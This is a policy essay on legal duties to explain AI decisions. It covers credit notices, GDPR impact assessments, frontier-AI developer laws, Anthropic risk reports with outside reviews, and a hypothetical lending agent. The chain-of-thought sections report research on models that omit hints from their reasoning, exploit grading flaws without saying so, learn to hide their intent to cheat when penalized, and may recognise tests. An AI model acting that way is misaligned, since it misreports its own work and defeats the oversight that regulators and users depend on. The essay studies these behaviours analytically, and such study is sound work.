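In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose that companies use impact assessments as the source of their explanations. European companies must already assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin, describing the planned use, the dangers to people and the safeguards. The explanations drawn from these assessments would have three layers, covering the system as a whole, its effects on groups of people and the individual decision. Regulators and outside experts could see more detail than the public.

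The group layer would add information missing from American credit notices. The applicants refused under a job-tenure rule could not tell from their letters that it fell more heavily on Black applicants. A group-level explanation would show the refusal rate for each group, and an expert with access to the full assessment could check whether the lender had looked for a fairer rule.

Drawing every layer from one record would also make it riskier for a company to give false reasons. If the company tells a regulator that its model relies mostly on payment history but mostly cites income in its letters, the regulator can ask about the difference. The main obstacle is that the GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments, and a company that expects to publish one may write it more cautiously.

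The proposal also depends on the quality of the assessment, and the one for the Canadian benefits model is discouraging. The department had to justify separate answers about how long the model's effects would last, its effects on people's rights, and its effects on their equality, dignity and privacy. It gave the same paragraph each time, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks. Asked why the model would have little effect on the environment, the department answered that officers would be able to focus on claims that needed attention. People reading a public explanation based on those answers would learn why the department wanted the model, but the underpaid woman would still not know why the model had predicted no change for her.

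## What carries over to advanced AI systems

Canada's benefits model does one job. An advanced AI system, meaning a general-purpose model or an agent built on one, may review loan files for one customer and write software for another. Lawmakers have little experience of explanation duties for such systems, so it is natural to argue from the older duties:

1. Duties to explain worked where somebody could check the reasons, the recipient could use them and somebody enforced the duty.
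2. Duties on advanced AI systems and their developers can meet those conditions.
3. Lawmakers should therefore build the new duties in the same way as the old ones.

The first premise is roughly right, though the evidence for it is thin, and hardly any studies have compared the same duty with and without the three conditions. Medical schools under federal oversight wrote slightly simpler consent forms, and some credit card lenders had not properly checked their explanation methods until examiners told them to. But decision aids improved patients' knowledge in many trials without any enforcement, so a useful explanation does not always need all three conditions.

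The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the premises, because a credit notice explains one decision and a consent conversation describes a treatment, while most new laws on AI developers require a report on the developer's conduct. A closer precedent for those laws is a company's report to its regulator, which even Ben-Shahar and Schneider left out of their attack on disclosure. The second premise therefore has to hold both for the reasons a model generates for its output and for a developer's account of its own conduct.

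### Whether a model's reasoning shows what drove its answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A lender could take its reasons directly from this text, without an attribution method to extract them, but the text may omit whatever decided the answer because nothing forces the model to mention it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.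 Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to do so on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned exploiting the flaw less than 2 percent of the time.

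Newer models acknowledge hints more often, at least in their reasoning, which users often don't see. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested more recent reasoning models whose weights are public. Overall, they acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time by one grading method and 82.6 percent by another, a difference large enough to change how models rank. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning and 0 percent of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not.

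Under a legal duty to explain, a rejected applicant would get something like the final answer. A lender that asks such a model to "explain the decision" and pastes the result into a letter may be sending the less accurate of two accounts, while the more accurate one remains in a log.

Hints are also easy to use without thinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, gave models hints for questions they could not otherwise answer. When a hint was so complicated that a model needed its chain of thought to use it, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the reasoning that the model was using it. So if an agent has to add up twelve months of bank transactions to find that an applicant's debts are too high, the sum will probably appear in its reasoning. But the agent doesn't need to work anything out to use a colleague's remark that the applicant seems unreliable, so it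 may follow the remark without mentioning it in its reasoning.

In a hint test, the researcher knows what caused the answer because they planted it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same fault without planting anything. One method was to ask a model whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate question, whether Y is larger than X. A model that says yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers by the reasoning it wrote. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because the method misses a model that gives consistent answers for reasons it never mentions.

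Lawmakers could make the better record, the agent's reasoning, less reliable by punishing lenders for what appears in it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Punishing lenders could have a similar effect if developers responded by training models to produce reasoning that looks lawful. Lenders' use of the CFPB's checklist has already shown how readily regulated companies learn the acceptable phrases. It seems wiser to require lenders to keep the reasoning and let examiners read it than to have examiners grade the text itself.

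### Explanations that persuade

Experiments suggest that people often can't spot a wrong explanation, which makes it more damaging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make their joint answers more accurate than showing only the system's confidence did.

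*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations from language models raised people's confidence in the answers even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate.

The participants were not loan officers, and a professional who reviews fifty files a day may become either more or less skeptical. Still, the result is a problem for laws that rely on a human reviewer. Colorado's statute requires the reviewer not to simply defer to the software, and a fluent two-page memo makes deferring easier. An officer who formed a view from the file before reading the memo would be better protected against this, but doing so would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

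### What developers must publish and report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to account for their conduct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

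| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's definition | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who owes the most | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Any provider of such a model |
| For the public | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Similar | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
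| For government | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's original bill would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That fits a wider pattern in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

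SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with," and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its danger thresholds. The developer chooses these thresholds and is then legally bound by them. A lender under Regulation B, by contrast, can't decide for itself what counts as a specific reason.

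The statute also borrows the old legal term "material." *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work will contribute to a disaster. British judges declined to reduce materiality to percentages, but California set numerical thresholds for the harm, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A doctor must consider what would matter to the individual patient, whereas a developer can ignore any harm below those thresholds. Its published reports may therefore contain nothing about loans, jobs or medical advice, however many people the model affects in those ways.

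Very few members of the public will read a safety framework, but they don't need to. Researchers, journalists, rival developers and officials can use one, because they have the time and training that a rejected credit applicant lacks. In this respect, the developer laws look stronger than the credit notice.

Enforcement is weaker under California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly says that the law makes developers disclose their intentions but does not verify that they comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more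 favorable. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own safeguards and the government checking their claims. But it shares the critics' concern about verification, and says California must strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

California has begun to fill the gap but does not yet require audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules on mandatory verification and embedded auditors, and on November 18 his office announced the next steps (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,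 2026).

### How specific the first documents are

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is mostly free of boilerplate. It argues from eight numbered claims about particular models, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2, and has a section on how its argument could be wrong, so another developer couldn't copy it. The claims themselves are less precise. One is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with the developer's, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated," and it is hard to say what evidence would refute that.

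Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the difficulty is general. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. On this view, it is too early to talk about auditing. A bank examiner can check a letter against a loan file because both refer to the same few facts, but there is no comparable record yet for checking a claim that "the risk is low." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

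Outsiders can check whether a developer's commitments change between versions of its safety framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For 64 percent of the material changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 percent when Zhu also gave credit to accounts that mentioned the commitment without saying how it changed.

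Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. These figures depend on judgment. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu was the only human coder, and a change that both weakened and strengthened commitments counted as a weakening. But most of his corrections to the model's coding went against his own finding, and anyone can recheck the work because he released the texts.

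The weakness he identifies is in the drafting. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but not to list what changed. Regulation B has nearly the opposite gap, since a lender must name the factor but need not explain why it counted. California's omission is worse, because nobody can assess a justification without knowing what it is supposed to justify. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring a marked-up copy showing the changes. Anthropic already publishes one for its main safety policy, while xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions.

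Developers can also choose which document the law attaches to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on using models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may well intend to do more than the framework requires, but a careful lawyer would still advise putting as little as possible in the document a court can enforce.

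### What reviewers see and readers don't

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its risk reports. These reviews are a better guide to how far to trust such reports than the public text alone. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because there was no public sign that the model had automated a field of research. Without that other evidence, it would likely have disagreed.

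A developer can be right that its model is safe and still give reasons that do not show that it is, just as a lender can give an inaccurate reason for a correct refusal.

The review of the August report is more troubling. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read the internal version, which included examples withheld from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." A reader of the public version could have accepted the same conclusion for a reason the reviewers found weak, and would have been less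 prepared for more capable models.

This is only one review, and a fairly light one that relied on the report alone. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and their conclusions did not change while it reviewed the draft. But a reader can't learn much from one case of restraint, because the power to suppress matters most when the findings are worse.

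Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic reasons that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it is showing that information to evaluators and letting them publish their conclusions. The first large test of this arrangement came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

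METR was free to say so, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silence, but CK won more against Dun & Bradstreet, because someone other than the company had to judge its claim of secrecy. Anthropic chose the evaluator and decided what the public could read. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents, for trade secrets among other reasons, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law would be closer to the European arrangement if a state official could read those full texts and overrule weak claims of secrecy.

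### An AI agent recommends refusing a loan

Suppose a woman applies for a $15,000 loan. An AI agent reads her application, her credit report, a year of bank statements and the lender's own notes. It recommends refusal in a well-written memo, citing debts that are too high for her income. One of the lender's notes, from a branch employee, reads "spoke to her, leaning decline." A loan officer accepts the recommendation within a minute.

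If the officer had studied the file, the lender would owe the applicant the officer's reasons. Since he only approved the memo, the reasons have to come from the agent, and the memo may not contain them. The lender can learn more about those reasons by running the agent again on altered copies of the file. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so the lender needs to run each copy several times. It might get these results.

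| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 |
| Employee's note removed | 5 |
| Debt payments lowered to a normal level | 14 |
| Both changes | 1 |

Removing the note cuts the refusals from 17 to 5. Lowering the debts cuts them only to 14, a difference that could easily be chance. A letter that cited her debts would include something the agent considered but omit what mattered most. The lender can hardly give "an employee was leaning toward refusal" as a principal reason, so it has to ask the employee why. This is the discipline the Senate committee hoped for, but it works here only because somebody ran the test.

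The method has limits. If the file contains 30 facts, removing each in turn takes 600 runs. If two facts are each enough for a refusal, removing one at a time can miss both, and testing every pair would take another 8,700 runs. The lender also can't repeat the test once the developer retires the model, which may happen before the end of the 25 months for which the lender must keep the file.

The three people with an interest in this decision need different things.

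| Recipient | What she or it should get | What today's methods can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The principal reasons, the facts behind them that she could correct, notice that software recommended refusal, and a person who can reverse it | All of it, except that the reasons may be false unless the lender tests them |
| Auditor | The file as the agent saw it, its instructions, the model version, the full reasoning, the officer's actions and a way to rerun the agent | Good records and reruns while the model is available; often only a summary of the reasoning if the model belongs to another company |
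| Regulator | Refusal rates by group, the share of letters that failed a rerun test, the results of appeals, and the power to pull any file | Counts and samples, but race often has to be estimated because lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages |

The applicant should not get the agent's full reasoning as her explanation. It could run to many pages, might expose other people's data and would still leave her to guess what mattered. It is more useful to an auditor, who can follow up on what it suggests by rerunning the agent.

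A lender could avoid much of this by using the agent only to pull facts from the documents, such as her monthly income and the number of late payments, and basing the decision on a short scorecard. The principal reasons would then come from the scorecard, and the agent's mistakes would be factual errors, which the applicant is well placed to catch. The lender would lose whatever the agent could pick up that a scorecard can't, but that is probably an acceptable tradeoff for a $15,000 loan.

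### Regulating results instead of reasons

If a model's reasons are so hard to verify, a regulator could test what the model does instead of asking for them. Bowen, Price, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real loan applications, changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models from three leading companies for recommendations. The models recommended refusal more often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

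A refusal letter would not have revealed this, because there is always a debt or a late payment to cite instead of race. The test did not require a theory of how the models work, and a regulator could repeat it every month on each new version. It is also hard to pass with boilerplate. Anyone who doubts that explanations make institutions behave better can reasonably argue that money spent on better letters should go to tests like this one.

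The first problem with that view is that good overall results can hide individual mistakes. Suppose the agent refuses a man a loan because it misread a transfer between his own accounts as a gambling debt. The lender's overall results may be excellent and its refusal rates equal across groups, but he will know there is a mistake to correct only if the lender gives him a reason specific to his case.

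Credit results are also incomplete, because a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether those it refused would have. A model that wrongly refuses a whole class of good borrowers can therefore look accurate for years. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but this would cost money, and few lenders will volunteer to do it.

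Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, he can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that an agent does something catastrophic less than once in a million tasks would take about three million trials without a catastrophe. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 catastrophes a day.

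Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and a capable model may be able to tell them apart from it. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its August report that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues more broadly that testing behavior cannot establish what regulators want to know about safety. The objection is serious, but it also applies to a model's explanations. A chain of thought is itself behavior, and a model that acts differently under observation could also write different reasons. Addressing the risk that a model conceals its aims requires other methods, such as examining its internal workings or limiting what it can do.

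Testing can't replace legal judgment either, because somebody has to decide which differences in results are unacceptable and what a company must do about them. In the fall of 2026, a lender might run the test on its own agent and find that a neutral factor led the agent to refuse twice as many Black applicants as White ones. But since July, when the CFPB's amendment took effect, Regulation B has no longer required the lender to justify that result unless someone can show that the lender meant to discriminate.
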